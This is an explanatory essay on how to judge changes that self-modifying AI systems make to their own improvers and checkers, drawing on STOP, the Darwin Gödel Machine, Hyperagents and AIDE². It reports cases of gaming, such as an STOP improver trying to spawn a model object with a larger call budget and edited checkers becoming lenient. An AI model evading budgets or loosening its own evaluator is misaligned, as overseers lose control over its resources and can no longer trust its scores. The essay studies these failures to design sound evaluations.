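# Evaluating changes to the process that produces and checks future changes

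## What a second-order change is and why task scores can mislead

A self-modifying system is a program that can rewrite parts of itself and then run in its rewritten form. I. J. Good speculated in 1966 about machines that design more capable successors, and in 1987 Jürgen Schmidhuber described learning systems that generate and evaluate modified versions of themselves. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO stored its own problem-solving rules of thumb as code, which it could alter and test. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this history and repeats Schmidhuber's criticism that EURISKO's success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted its output and pruned unproductive rules.

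Most current systems pair a large language model (an AI system that writes text and code on request) with ordinary code that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and order of work. In many of them, the model stays fixed and the system edits the code around it. A person or rule then decides which edits to keep, usually based on a score on a set of tasks. That score is reasonable evidence about an edit that changes how the system does those tasks, but much weaker evidence about one that changes how the system will make and judge later edits.

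### The loop of a self-modifying system

A round starts with the improver, the part of the system that proposes and writes edits. It reads the current code, and usually a record of earlier results, and produces a changed version. The checker scores that version, usually by running the task agent (the part that does the work) on a batch of tasks. An acceptance rule determines from the score whether to keep or reject the edit. The next round starts from the version that was kept, and if a kept edit changed the improver, the changed improver writes the next edit.

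*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that follows this pattern to improve at programming. It begins with one coding agent that has two tools, a command line and a file editor. The agent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a feature and writes it into its own code. The new version then attempts ten coding problems, and more if it does well on those.

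Under the system's loose acceptance rule, any version that compiles and can still edit code enters an archive, even if it scores poorly. The system then draws the parents of the next versions from the archive. An agent's odds of being chosen rise with its score and fall with the number of children it already has. Acceptance in such a system is therefore partly a matter of degree, because a low-scoring edit stays in the archive but has fewer chances to produce later versions.

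### First-order and second-order changes

A first-order change alters how a system does its task without altering how it makes and judges later changes. A second-order change alters the process that proposes, criticises, tests or accepts later changes.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that made both first-order and second-order changes. One of its tasks was to predict whether a conference had accepted a given research paper. The first-order changes included some early edits that only told the task agent to adopt a "rigorous" persona, and later ones that replaced this with checklists and explicit decision rules. The system also wrote itself a small module that records each generation's score and computes whether recent generations beat earlier ones. Adding this module was a second-order change because it serves the improver, which can consult the record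 before writing the next edit.

Many rounds of first-order change do not amount to a second-order change. In AIDE², an example from *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an inner research agent accumulated accepted rewrites, but the outer program that wrote them stayed the same throughout the main run. The survey uses "improver" for the whole mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. Using the term only for the part that proposes and writes changes makes it possible to say which part an edit touched. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) similarly separates structural changes, which alter the improver, from criterion changes, which alter the evaluator or the definition of success, and both kinds are second-order.

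A single edit can change both how a system does its tasks and how it makes or checks later changes. The coding agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine solves test problems and also rewrites itself, so a better file editor helps it do both. Code that several parts share has the same effect. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose checkers can also change. In one programming run, 83 percent of the accepted code edits touched code used by both the programmer and the reviewer that graded its work.

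A change is second-order if it alters how later edits are produced or accepted. File names and component labels are a poor guide to this. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, proves that a designer can move a validity test from the stage that admits records to the stage that verifies them without changing which tasks the system can solve.

### Three ways a task score fails

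The simplest way a task score can mislead is by being measured too early. When the Hyperagents system added a record of its past scores, the record could only improve performance through the later edits it helped to choose. A test in the same round would have found little or no benefit.

The ranking of two edits can also depend on when they are compared. Suppose edit A raises the task score by 5 points now and by 1 point in each later round, while edit B lowers it by 2 points now and raises it by 2 in each later round. After n later rounds, A has added a total of 5 + n points and B has added −2 + 2n. The totals are equal at n = 7, and B leads from n = 8 onward. An evaluator who tests immediately sees +5 for A and −2 for B, and picks A. A rule that accepts only edits with an immediate gain rejects B even when A is not available.

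The two scores meet after a number of rounds equal to the initial gap divided by the difference in growth per round, here 7 divided by 1. If B had added only 1.1 points per round, they would have met after 70 rounds instead of seven. So how long to wait depends on growth rates that nobody knows when the edit arrives. Waiting is also risky, because most edits that initially lower the score by 2 points are probably just bad, and at that stage they look exactly like B.

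Designers of these systems know about this problem. Zhang, Hu and colleagues keep weak agents in their archive because some may prove useful only much later. Iacob and colleagues state that an agent's own success rate poorly predicts the success of its descendants, meaning the versions that come from it directly or through further edits. Choosing parents at random reduces the problem. Under the formula in *Hyperagents*, if A and B were the only two candidates, neither had children yet, and the formula's reference score equalled the score before the edits, B would still become the next parent about 42 percent of the time. A rule that kept only the top scorer would never choose it.

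The second failure is that a task score may not measure skill at self-modification. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues give the example of a system that gets better at writing poems without necessarily getting better at modifying its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine reduces this problem by working on programming, where both the benchmark tasks and self-modification involve coding. The paper states its assumption that a higher benchmark score means a better ability to self-modify. This is plausible for programming, though fixing a bug in someone else's repository is a different job from working out why one's own earlier edits went wrong. There is much less reason to accept the assumption outside programming.

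One could score the improver directly. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, do this with an improver I that is itself a short program. It takes a scoring function u, a starting solution s and a language model L, and returns a solution I(u, s, L) that ought to score higher. The improver's own score is its average result over a set D of tasks:

û(I) = (1/|D|) · Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D.

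The system then gives the improver its own code as the solution to improve, with û as the scoring function, so the version after round t is I_t = I_(t−1)(û, I_(t−1), L). Unlike a plain task score, û measures how well an improver makes edits. But it measures edits to task solutions, and in the next round the improver has to edit an improver. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that an improver with better results on the tasks "need not be better at optimizing itself". They defend the choice with two arguments, which they present only as intuitions. The first is that the two skills are likely to go together, and the second is that selecting for one round's gain may also work over many rounds.

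In the third failure, the edit changes the checker that scores it. For example, a system that writes papers might contain a reviewing program that accepts 20 out of 100. If an edit makes the reviewer more lenient, so that it accepts 40 of the same 100 papers, the score doubles even though the papers haven't changed. Conversely, an edit that makes a lax reviewer properly strict will lower the score, so a rule that keeps only edits that raise the score will reject real improvements to the checker.

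Chen and colleagues cite a study of self-play, in which a model generates its own practice material. The model's judge accepted more and more of its outputs, while accuracy on a hidden test with exact answers stayed flat. They also cite a robotics study in which accepted changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, yet the robot never succeeded at the target task. This can happen even if the checker never changes, because its tests may have measured the wrong thing from the start. If the checker can be edited, those edits can widen the gap between passing the tests and succeeding at the task.

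The three failures need different remedies. Waiting longer helps with the first but not the third, because a lenient reviewer stays lenient however long the evaluation runs. A fixed and honest checker solves the third failure but does not address the second.

Even a genuine rise in the score may not show what improved, as Lu demonstrates with a toy problem small enough to count every case. A repair agent must turn a small logic program into one that matches a hidden target. The program has seven gates, each of which can be AND, OR or XOR, giving 3⁷ = 2,187 possible programs. If the agent tries them blindly, it needs 1,094 calls to the checker on average to succeed. If it remembers each failed test case and skips candidates that would fail the same case again, it needs about 10 calls on average and never more than 35. On a benchmark that allowed 35 calls per target, this second-order change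 would raise the success rate from 1.6 percent to 100 percent, even though both versions of the agent can solve the same 2,187 targets when given enough calls.

Lu's other edit lets the agent change all seven gates instead of only four, which raises the number of targets it can reach from 81 to 2,187. The average blind search also grows, from 41 calls to 1,094, so on a tight call budget the edit could lower the task score even though it makes more than two thousand new targets reachable.

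### Why a higher judge only moves the question

If task scores cannot be trusted to judge a changed improver, *Hyperagents* explains why adding a separate, fixed program just to assess and revise improvers does not solve the problem. A fixed improver limits the system to the edits that its design can produce. A program one level up can revise the improver, but that program is then the fixed one, and it is unclear whether it judges improvers well and what would improve it if it does not. Adding a third level raises the same questions about that level, and so on without end.

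For this reason, some designers combine the task agent and the improver in one program that can edit all of itself. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue more generally, in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, that learning loops fixed by human designers are rigid, transfer poorly between kinds of task, and fall behind as the agents grow more capable. It is a position paper that argues for this direction more than it measures the benefit.

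A program can rewrite its own rewriting rules without circularity because the old rules produce the new ones before the new ones take effect. In *Dalek* (Xie, 2026), a design for a self-reproducing agent, the current rules stay fixed while they construct one successor, and any revised rules take effect only in that successor. For example, version 5 writes version 6 under version 5's rules, even if version 6 contains different ones.

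That arrangement removes the tower of editors but leaves open who judges the changes. If the single program also chose its own tests and pass mark, nothing outside it would limit the third failure. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues therefore kept the evaluator and the task data out of the program's reach, partly to prevent it from gaming its evaluation. They note that every implemented system has some fixed boundary, even if it is only the hardware. Xie also separates writing code from judging it, using a language model to write new code and a separate compiler to accept or reject it.

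### What four systems can edit

The systems introduced so far place the boundary differently. In the last row, an anchor is a fixed set of cases with known answers that the system uses to score the checkers.

| System | Editable | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The improver's code | Language model, task scoring functions, number of rounds |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's code, including its tools and workflow | Language model, benchmark, archive, choice of parents |
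| Hyperagents | Task agent and improver, including prompts, tools and memory | Language model, evaluator, task data, number of rounds, choice of parents (in the main experiments) |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Task agents, checkers and improver | Language models, scoring harness, anchor, rule for replacing checkers, budget |

The language model is fixed in every row, which is why Zelikman and colleagues do not call their own system full recursive self-improvement. The final standard also comes from outside the editable code in every row, and it deserves the closest look. If the Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmark does not detect some kind of damage, the system has no other standard for finding it. Xie proposes a useful rule that every mechanism that can affect a claimed property must belong either to the machine or to a declared host. For a second-order change, this means listing what the edit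 could affect before anyone reads the score.

### The questions an evaluator has to answer

Chen and colleagues distinguish a product claim, that the final system performs better, from a process claim, that the method of improving it has some property, such as being repeatable or getting better. They examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving, and 90 percent reported some test of the product beyond the tasks used during development. Such tests do not show whether the process claims are true. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of work on robots, further separates the finding that successors inherited a revised process from the finding that the revised process produces better successors.

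An evaluator deciding whether to accept a second-order change therefore needs to know more than whether the score went up. The evaluator should first check whether the changed improver produces better results than the old one from the same start and with the same budget, then look at what the edit's descendants achieve and how much of that is due to the edit. The answer will depend on the tasks, the scale of the trial and the horizon (how many steps or later edits the evaluator observes before judging), so someone has to choose these and justify the choice. Because results are noisy and a system may try hundreds of edits, the evaluator also needs a rule that guards against picking an edit whose high score was due to luck.

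If the edit changed a checker, the evaluator must ask whether the checker has in effect approved itself, and what fixed evidence could be used to judge the new one. For some edits, a proof may be able to replace trials. The evaluator must then ask what unchecked assumptions the proof rests on, and how well such assumptions have held up in software, where people already rely on proof checkers and on compilers that compile themselves. The hardest case is an AI laboratory that changes its own research process, because nobody can rerun the past year with the old methods to see what difference the change made.

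## Testing whether a changed improver produces better results

The most direct way to judge a changed improver is to give it the same job as the old one and compare the agents they produce. Both improvers start from the same agents and work on the same tasks with the same budget. If the new improver's agents score higher on held-out tasks, which were not used to make or choose the edits, the new improver is better at this job and at this scale.

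An evaluator can compare the original and changed improvers in two ways. In a head-to-head trial, the evaluator freezes both improvers and has each edit the same starting program. In a frozen-improver control, the evaluator runs the whole self-modifying system twice, once as designed and once with the original improver doing all the editing. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) builds this control into its definition of recursive self-improvement, which it counts as shown only when the changed process makes the next improvement better than a frozen process would.

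### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman and colleagues ran an early test of this idea with the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP). Its first improver, the seed, is a few lines of code that prompt the model for several improved versions of a program, score each with the task's scoring function and return the best. In every round, the current improver rewrites its own code to raise û, the average task score defined earlier, which the researchers call the meta-utility.

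The main experiment used a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A hidden rule picks some positions in a 10-bit string and labels the string by whether those positions contain an odd or even number of ones. A program must learn to label new strings from examples, some of which have the wrong label. During self-improvement the system scored improvers on 20 instances of the puzzle, and the researchers later scored them on 50 new instances.

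The average test score over five runs rose across the first three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 3 of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained 3 percent or more. One of GPT-3.5's failures shows how the meta-utility can favour a bad improver. Some strategies it proposed gave each line a small chance of having text replaced at random. This did little harm to the short programs that solved the puzzle, but it damaged the improver's longer code.

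Zelikman and colleagues also took one of the better improvers after four rounds with GPT-4 and compared it with the seed improver on five new problems, giving both the same starting solutions. The new improver scored higher on all five, but the margins varied widely. On 3-SAT, which asks for values that satisfy a set of logical clauses, the seed's programs scored 21.2 percent and the new improver's scored 75.1 percent. On a version of the quadratic assignment problem, which asks where to place facilities to keep costs low, the scores were 20.6 and 22.1 percent. This is good evidence that one chosen improver beat the seed at improving short programs, but it does not show how a typical run would have turned out.

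In the same experiments, when the researchers did not strictly enforce equal limits on model calls, the system selected improvers that ignored the limits because they performed better. One proposed improver tried to create a new copy of the model object with a larger budget. The budget therefore has to be enforced outside the improver's own code. Even within the limits, the number of calls an improver makes can affect its score. A simple loop that kept asking for improvements until it had used its whole budget scored 64.2 percent on the parity puzzle, against about 61 percent for the seed.

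### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its frozen-improver control

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 80 rounds. On SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks it attempted, up from 20.0 percent for the initial agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

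These scores are evidence about the improver only if skill at coding is also skill at self-modification, as the researchers assume. That is plausible for implementing a described feature, but a fixed, handwritten procedure produces the description. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Hyperagents* that this procedure gives a language model the agent's code, the log of an attempt and the test results, and prompts it to propose one improvement. The agent cannot edit this step, so the system can get better at implementing proposed changes while its method of choosing them stays the same.

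The frozen-improver control tests the assumption more directly. In the normal system, a chosen parent agent a writes its own successor, a′ = a.modify(a). In the control, the initial agent a₀ writes every successor, a′ = a₀.modify(a). The archive, the choice of parents and the number of rounds are the same in both. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that the control improved early and then levelled off, while the full system continued to improve and finished higher on both benchmarks. We would expect this result if the edits had made the agents better at editing.

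It is not proof, partly because the two runs may have used different amounts of compute, even though each made the same number of edits over eighty rounds. The changes the system discovered included making several attempts at a task and having another model pick the best one. An agent that works this way on benchmark problems would probably do so when rewriting itself too, and would then use more compute per edit than a₀ does. The control also measures only the combined effect of all the changes made over the run, so an evaluator cannot use it to decide which edits to keep.

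In the paper's transfer tests, the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the initial agent's score, although the run had never used Polyglot tasks. This is evidence that the agent is better at coding in general, but not that it is better at improving agents. Testing that would require having it edit other agents and measuring how well they perform.

### Improvement@k

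The Hyperagents system let Zhang, Zhao and colleagues test the improver and the task agent separately. They began with the frozen-improver control, running each version of the system five times for 100 rounds. The runs optimised two tasks together: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and writing reward functions (the scoring rules used to train a simulated robot). The first column of scores below shows accuracy. Brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals for the median.

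| System | Paper review, test score | Robot rewards, test score |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Improver frozen | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Improver editable | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

The differences between the last two rows are statistically significant. But a whole-run comparison mixes changes to the improver with changes to the agents it works on. To measure the improver alone, the researchers defined a score called improvement@k, or imp@k. It takes an improver M and a starting task agent A. M may generate up to k new task agents, working from A and from the agents it has already made, and M itself stays fixed throughout. From these, the evaluator picks the agent A* with the highest score on a validation set, which is a set of tasks reserved for making such choices. Then

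imp@k(M, A) = s(A*) − s(A),

where s is the score on a separate set of test tasks. Choosing on one set and measuring on another matters because the highest of 50 noisy scores will usually be partly luck.

The researchers measured imp@50 on grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems, a task the earlier runs had not included. The agent sees a problem, a candidate solution, a reference solution and marking guidelines, then chooses one of four grades. Its score is the share of 100 test solutions on which its grade matches that of human experts.

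The initial improver, starting from the initial task agent, had a median imp@50 of 0.0 over five runs. Improvers and task agents transferred from the paper-review and robotics runs had an imp@50 of 0.630, with an interval of 0.540 to 0.630. The researchers also transferred agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand to the earlier tasks. Those agents had an imp@50 of 0.0, even though their own runs had produced good paper reviewers. So a system can do well in its original domain without acquiring an improver that works elsewhere.

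A transferred program contains both an improver and a task agent, and either might explain the score of 0.630, so the researchers transferred each one separately. The transferred improver scored 0.620 (0.550 to 0.660) when it started from the initial task agent. The initial improver scored 0.100 (0.0 to 0.560) when it started from the transferred task agent. With neither part transferred, the score was 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130). Transferring the improver alone produced nearly all of the median gain.

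This component swap is the clearest evidence among these systems that edits made one improver better than another. The transferred improvers had acquired general tools that plausibly help on any task, such as a record of past scores and a memory of what earlier edits had done. The researchers linked these tools to the improvement by reading the code, and did not remove each tool in turn to measure its contribution.

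### What the jump from 0.0 to 0.630 measures

The starting score of 0.0 understates what the initial agent could do. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues explain that it failed because the evaluator could not read its answers, which were not in the required format. An agent that graded every solution perfectly but in the wrong format would also have scored 0.0. Once an edit fixes the format, the score can jump to whatever level the underlying language model can reach with its existing prompt.

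That level may already be high. ProofAutoGrader, a handwritten grader that sends the model one detailed prompt, scores 0.670 on the same test. The wide interval for the transferred task agent also fits this explanation. Its upper end of 0.560 means that at least one of the five runs with the initial improver reached that score, even though the median was only 0.100. Perhaps only some runs got past the format problem, and those did reasonably well. The median and interval can't confirm this, but the individual logs could.

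Repairing a broken agent is part of an improver's job, so the result still counts in the transferred improver's favour. It reliably produced a working grader within 50 rounds, and the initial improver did not. It is unclear how much the transferred improver would add to an agent that already works. In one experiment, the researchers paired it with ProofAutoGrader and ran 200 more rounds, with the improver free to change. The test score rose from 0.670 to 0.700, and accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601. Crediting the transferred improver with these gains would require a matching run that started from ProofAutoGrader with the initial improver.

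The format problem, which caused the initial agent to score 0.0 on paper review, also affects the frozen-improver control. Because the runs optimised both tasks together, an agent that failed a short preliminary test on either task received no full evaluation on either. A frozen improver that never fixed the review format would therefore have had poorer feedback on its robot rewards. The robot-reward gap, 0.213 to 0.372, is more informative than the paper-review gap, 0.0 to 0.710, but the two results are not independent.

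The way the transferred agents were selected is another reason for care. The researchers chose one agent from each earlier run based on how much its descendants had improved on it, giving less weight to later gains. They selected the agents on paper review and robotics and tested them on mathematics grading, so the selection did not use the new task's answers. But the 0.630 is for improvers picked from runs of 100 rounds, and a randomly chosen one might do worse. The comparison also gives both sides 50 rounds on the new task and does not count the earlier runs that produced the transferred improver. Leaving those runs out is reasonable if the improver will be used for many future tasks, but much less so if it will be used for only one.

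Most of the large advantage seen at 50 rounds disappeared when both systems could keep editing their improvers for 200 rounds. The transferred agents reached 0.640 (0.550 to 0.720) and the initial agent reached 0.610 (0.510 to 0.680), a difference that was not significant. With only five runs each, this does not establish that the two are equal. The most likely explanation is that transfer gave the system a head start.

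The initial system scored 0.0 after 50 rounds with its improver frozen and 0.610 after 200 rounds with it editable. Because the runs differed in length, these scores don't show that the system rebuilt its own improver. The initial improver might have solved the format problem given another 150 rounds. A frozen run of 200 rounds would settle this.

All these results also come from runs with a fixed evaluator and a fixed rule for choosing parents, and the researchers say they have not established unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. Imp@k would not establish it either because, like STOP's meta-utility, it does not measure how well an improver writes the next improver. The AIDE² experiment came closer to measuring this.

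### AIDE²: a better agent or a better improver?

In July 2026, Weco, which builds an automated machine-learning researcher called AIDE, reported an experiment called AIDE². An outer agent rewrote the code of an inner research agent, whose job was to improve programs for tasks such as machine learning and algorithm design. The figures here come from *AIDE²* (2026), a blog post by the software company Noqta that summarises Weco's report.

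The outer agent ran for 100 steps over eight days. It kept a rewrite only if the new inner agent beat the previous best, and it rejected about 90 percent of them, leaving seven successive improvements. Weco compared two of these, AIDE47 and AIDE85, with a version its engineers had tuned by hand for two years. Both beat that version on three benchmarks that the outer agent had not used, and both also beat the agent the process had started from.

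Weco tested the product carefully, fixing the budget in dollars so that a new agent could not win just by spending more. AIDE85 made its prompts 16 times shorter and used the savings to run more search steps within the same budget, which is a real gain in efficiency. Because the inner agent's job is to improve programs, a better inner agent is already a better improver in the ordinary sense that STOP's improvers were.

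Weco also tested whether AIDE47 was better at improving research agents. It put AIDE47 in the outer position, where it had to rewrite the inner agent. AIDE47 converged in about 20 steps, against about 40 for the original outer agent, but showed no statistically significant advantage in the final level reached. Noqta concludes that each generation had improved the product but not yet the process. Weco likewise did not claim to have reached the stage where improved agents are better at improving other agents.

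That conclusion is right about the final level but a little too strong about the process. If the difference in speed is real, AIDE47 is the better choice for anyone who can run 20 steps but not 40. But Noqta gives no error range for the two speeds, and according to its summary, the nested design compounds measurement noise. There is therefore good evidence of a better research agent, suggestive evidence of a faster improver, and no evidence of an improver that reaches a higher level. The Hyperagents results are similar, with a large lead at 50 rounds and little or none at 200. An evaluator who reports only one budget could miss this pattern.

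### Spending the same budget without an improver

A fair trial between two improvers still omits a third option, which is to use neither and spend the money on more attempts at the tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this option against harness evolution, a search in which a fixed improver repeatedly revises the code around a language model (the harness). The experiment concerns first-order changes, because nothing edits the improver. But it shows how much of an apparent improvement can come from extra attempts, and trials of changed improvers face the same problem.

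The experiment used Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line, and allowed each method five rounds or attempts per task. Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and picks one. Sequential refinement makes five attempts in a row, each informed by the one before. Harness evolution revises one harness for all the tasks, while harness scaling revises a separate harness for each task. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over three language models. In the last column, a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts succeeded.

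| Method | No tests available | Tests available, one answer | Tests available, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Harness evolution came last among the four methods in every column. Without tests to guide it, it did slightly worse than a single attempt with the initial harness, and with GPT-5.4 the score fell from 75.3 to 69.7 percent. The middle column overstates the gap between parallel sampling and harness evolution, because parallel sampling used the benchmark's own tests to pick a successful attempt, while harness evolution had to solve the task from scratch with its final harness. In the last column, which is a fairer comparison, parallel sampling leads by only 3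 points.

The researchers also split the benchmark into 45 tasks for evolving harnesses, 10 for choosing among them and 34 for testing. The average test score was 63.2 percent both before and after evolution. This rules out a large general gain on these tasks but not a small one, since each of the 34 test tasks is worth about 3 points.

The results were different on long games, where agents had more room to improve and received more detailed feedback. On 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent must discover the rules by playing, the researchers compared sequential refinement with a version that could also rewrite its harness. Rewriting the harness raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents wrote useful tools for themselves, such as one that compares successive frames of a game. On five other games with a 12-hour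 limit, the gains were smaller, from 48.3 to 54.7 and from 45.9 to 49.8.

These gains came from adapting to each game while playing it, so they do not show that the adapted harness would help with a new game. Both sides of the ARC-AGI-3 comparison had a budget of 2,000 actions, but that does not limit how much text a model generates between actions. A budget in dollars, as in AIDE², is harder to get around.

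Even on held-out tasks, a changed agent can score higher just because it uses more computation. Suppose an edit makes an agent attempt every task five times and keep the best answer. Its score will rise on new tasks, but running the old agent five times and keeping the best answer would raise the score as much. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) presents a method for dividing the gains from harness evolution into overfitting to the development tasks, extra computation at the time of use, and a remainder, which is the most that could be due to general improvement. In many of the settings studied, overfitting or extra computation explained a large share of the gain. The Darwin Gödel Machine added a several-attempts feature of this kind to itself, so some of its rise from 20 to 50 percent may also have come from using more computation on each task.

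### A swap design for a new improver

An evaluator with an old and a new version of a self-modifying system can combine these lessons in one experiment. It has four cells, pairing each improver with each task agent, and every improver stays frozen. Let Y(i, a) be the gain on held-out tasks after k rounds when improver i starts from task agent a. The component swap in *Hyperagents* provides values for all four cells, with k = 50:

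| | Old task agent | New task agent |
|---|---|---|
| Old improver | 0.0 | 0.100 |
| New improver | 0.620 | 0.630 |

Reading down a column shows the effect of changing the improver, which is 0.620 with the old task agent and 0.530 with the new one, an average of 0.575. Reading across a row shows the effect of changing the task agent, which is 0.100 with the old improver and 0.010 with the new one, an average of 0.055. These differences are rough because they compare medians from five runs. Still, the larger effect of changing the improver suggests that the new system's advantage did not come entirely from its task agent.

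The gain might appear only in the cell where both the improver and the task agent are new, for example if the new improver relies on detailed logs that only the new task agent writes. The edit would then be useful as a whole, but an evaluator should not expect the new improver to help with other agents.

The swap works only if replacing the improver leaves the task agent unchanged. The two may share code, as the programmer and its reviewer did in the Red Queen Gödel Machine. The simplest solution is to give each part its own copy of everything it uses, such as a file editor, before swapping.

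The starting agents should already produce valid answers. A few lines of code that read the answer in any reasonable format would have removed the main ambiguity in the 0.630 result. When the two task agents start with different scores, the evaluator should report final scores alongside gains, since a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 may be harder than one from 0.0 to 0.1.

All four cells need the same language model, the same rule for choosing parents and the same limit on total cost, enforced from outside the code under test. That limit should cover both the improver's model calls and the task agent's. A fifth run, with no improver, should spend the same amount on repeated attempts by the old task agent. If this run matches the best of the four cells, the improvers have added no gain beyond what extra attempts can achieve. Any final agents should also be compared at an equal cost per task, because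 a new agent may be better only when it is allowed to spend more.

Recording the results after, say, 10, 50 and 200 rounds would show whether a new improver achieves better results or only reaches the same results sooner. Either can justify accepting it, but a faster start matters little to someone who always runs the system for 200 rounds.

To test whether the new improver is also better at improving improvers, the evaluator can have both versions rewrite the old improver's code, then freeze the rewritten improvers and measure imp@k for each. This takes much more compute. Four cells, each with five runs of 50 rounds, require 1,000 generated agents. If each of the two improvers produces five rewrites, and measuring each rewrite takes five runs of 50 rounds, the test requires 2,500 more.

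## Crediting an edit with what its descendants achieve

An evaluator can't run a four-cell swap, with its thousand extra agents, for every edit. But a self-modifying system produces some evidence as it runs, because it builds new versions on top of the edits it has kept, and the results of those versions show what the edits led to. An acceptance rule can therefore keep an edit provisionally and judge it later by everything that followed. An edit that lowers the score at first can then still get credit for the later edits it made possible.

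### The success-story algorithm

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) applies an early rule of this kind, the success-story algorithm, to a learner with one continuous life. The learner acts, sometimes receives reward, and sometimes edits its own policy, the set of probabilities from which it picks its next action. The clock never resets, and it keeps running while the learner edits or tests itself. An edit that leads to a lot of slow computation therefore has to bring enough extra reward to make up for the time.

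Before each edit, the learner saves the old values on a stack, a pile from which it can remove only the top item. At certain moments, called checkpoints, the algorithm reviews the edits. It uses markers on the stack, each of which records the time and the total reward at an earlier checkpoint. The edits made after that checkpoint lie above its marker. The review has four steps:

1. Find the top marker. If there is none, place one for the present moment and end the review.
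2. Compute the reward per unit time since the top marker, and since the marker below it (or since the start of life, if there is no marker below).
3. If the rate since the top marker is higher, keep everything, add a marker for the present moment and end the review.
4. Otherwise, undo all the edits above the top marker, remove that marker and go back to step 1.

Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let t₁, t₂ and so on be the times of the surviving markers, oldest first. After each review,

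R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

So the average reward from each surviving marker to the present is higher than the average from the one before it to the present.

Suppose a checkpoint comes at time 100, when the total reward is 130, a lifetime rate of 1.3. The learner made one edit at time 40, when its total reward was 40, and another at time 70, when it was 90. The rate since time 70 is (130 − 90)/(100 − 70) = 1.33, and the rate since time 40 is (130 − 40)/(100 − 40) = 1.5. Because 1.33 is below 1.5, the algorithm undoes the edit made at time 70, even though 1.33 is above the lifetime rate. It then keeps the edit made at time 40 because 1.5 is above the lifetime rate of 1.3.

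Between times 40 and 70, the learner earned 50 units of reward, or 1.67 per step. After the edit at time 70, the rate fell to 1.33. A comparison with the lifetime average would have hidden the fall, because that average includes the slow period before time 40. The newer edit would have received credit for an improvement that came from the older one.

The result also depends on when the checkpoint comes. Suppose the edit at time 70 was slow to increase rewards, and the learner would have earned 3 units per step from time 100 onward. At a checkpoint at time 130, the total reward would be 220. The rate since time 70 would be 2.17 and the rate since time 40 would be 2.0, so the edit would be kept. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that when nobody knows how long rewards will take, there is no good way to fix the checkpoints in advance. Their design lets the learner influence the timing through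 an instruction that ends a batch of edits and sets how many rewards must arrive before the next review. The learner can use this instruction to give slow edits more time, but also to delay the review of bad ones.

### What the algorithm did in experiments

In one experiment, the learner had to find its way to seven goals of increasing difficulty in a maze of 23 by 23 squares. The researchers introduced the harder goals in stages. A search procedure tried short programs for steering through the maze. After each success, a fixed learning rule raised the probability of the instructions that had worked, which changed how the system searched for later solutions.

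The full sequence of tasks took about 1.82 million steps with the learning rule alone, and about 873,000 when the success-story algorithm undid some of the rule's edits. At the end, 63 changes to the search probabilities were still in force with the algorithm, compared with 996 without it. Each version used its own best learning rate. At many other learning rates, the version without the algorithm failed completely.

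Part of the saving came from undoing edits that had looked like successes. After the learner reached the fifth goal, its search probabilities favoured the shortest program for that goal so strongly that it had difficulty finding a program for the sixth. As time passed without enough new reward, the reward rate since those edits fell, and the algorithm undid them before the learner reached the sixth goal. A test straight after the fifth goal would have approved these edits, because they made that goal easier to reach.

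In another experiment, the learner's own instructions made the edits, including edits to how often it would edit itself. It had to compute a series of functions, ending with (x + y − z)⁸. It made about 500,000 self-modifications over roughly 100 million trials, and about 200 of them survived. The learner soon raised the frequency of self-modification, then lowered it when there was little left to learn. Schmidhuber and colleagues say it is hard to tell how far the system used self-modification to learn how to modify itself. They estimate that random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of undoing edits, because the learner also trained on easier functions first. The maze experiment is better evidence because it compares the same learner with and without the algorithm.

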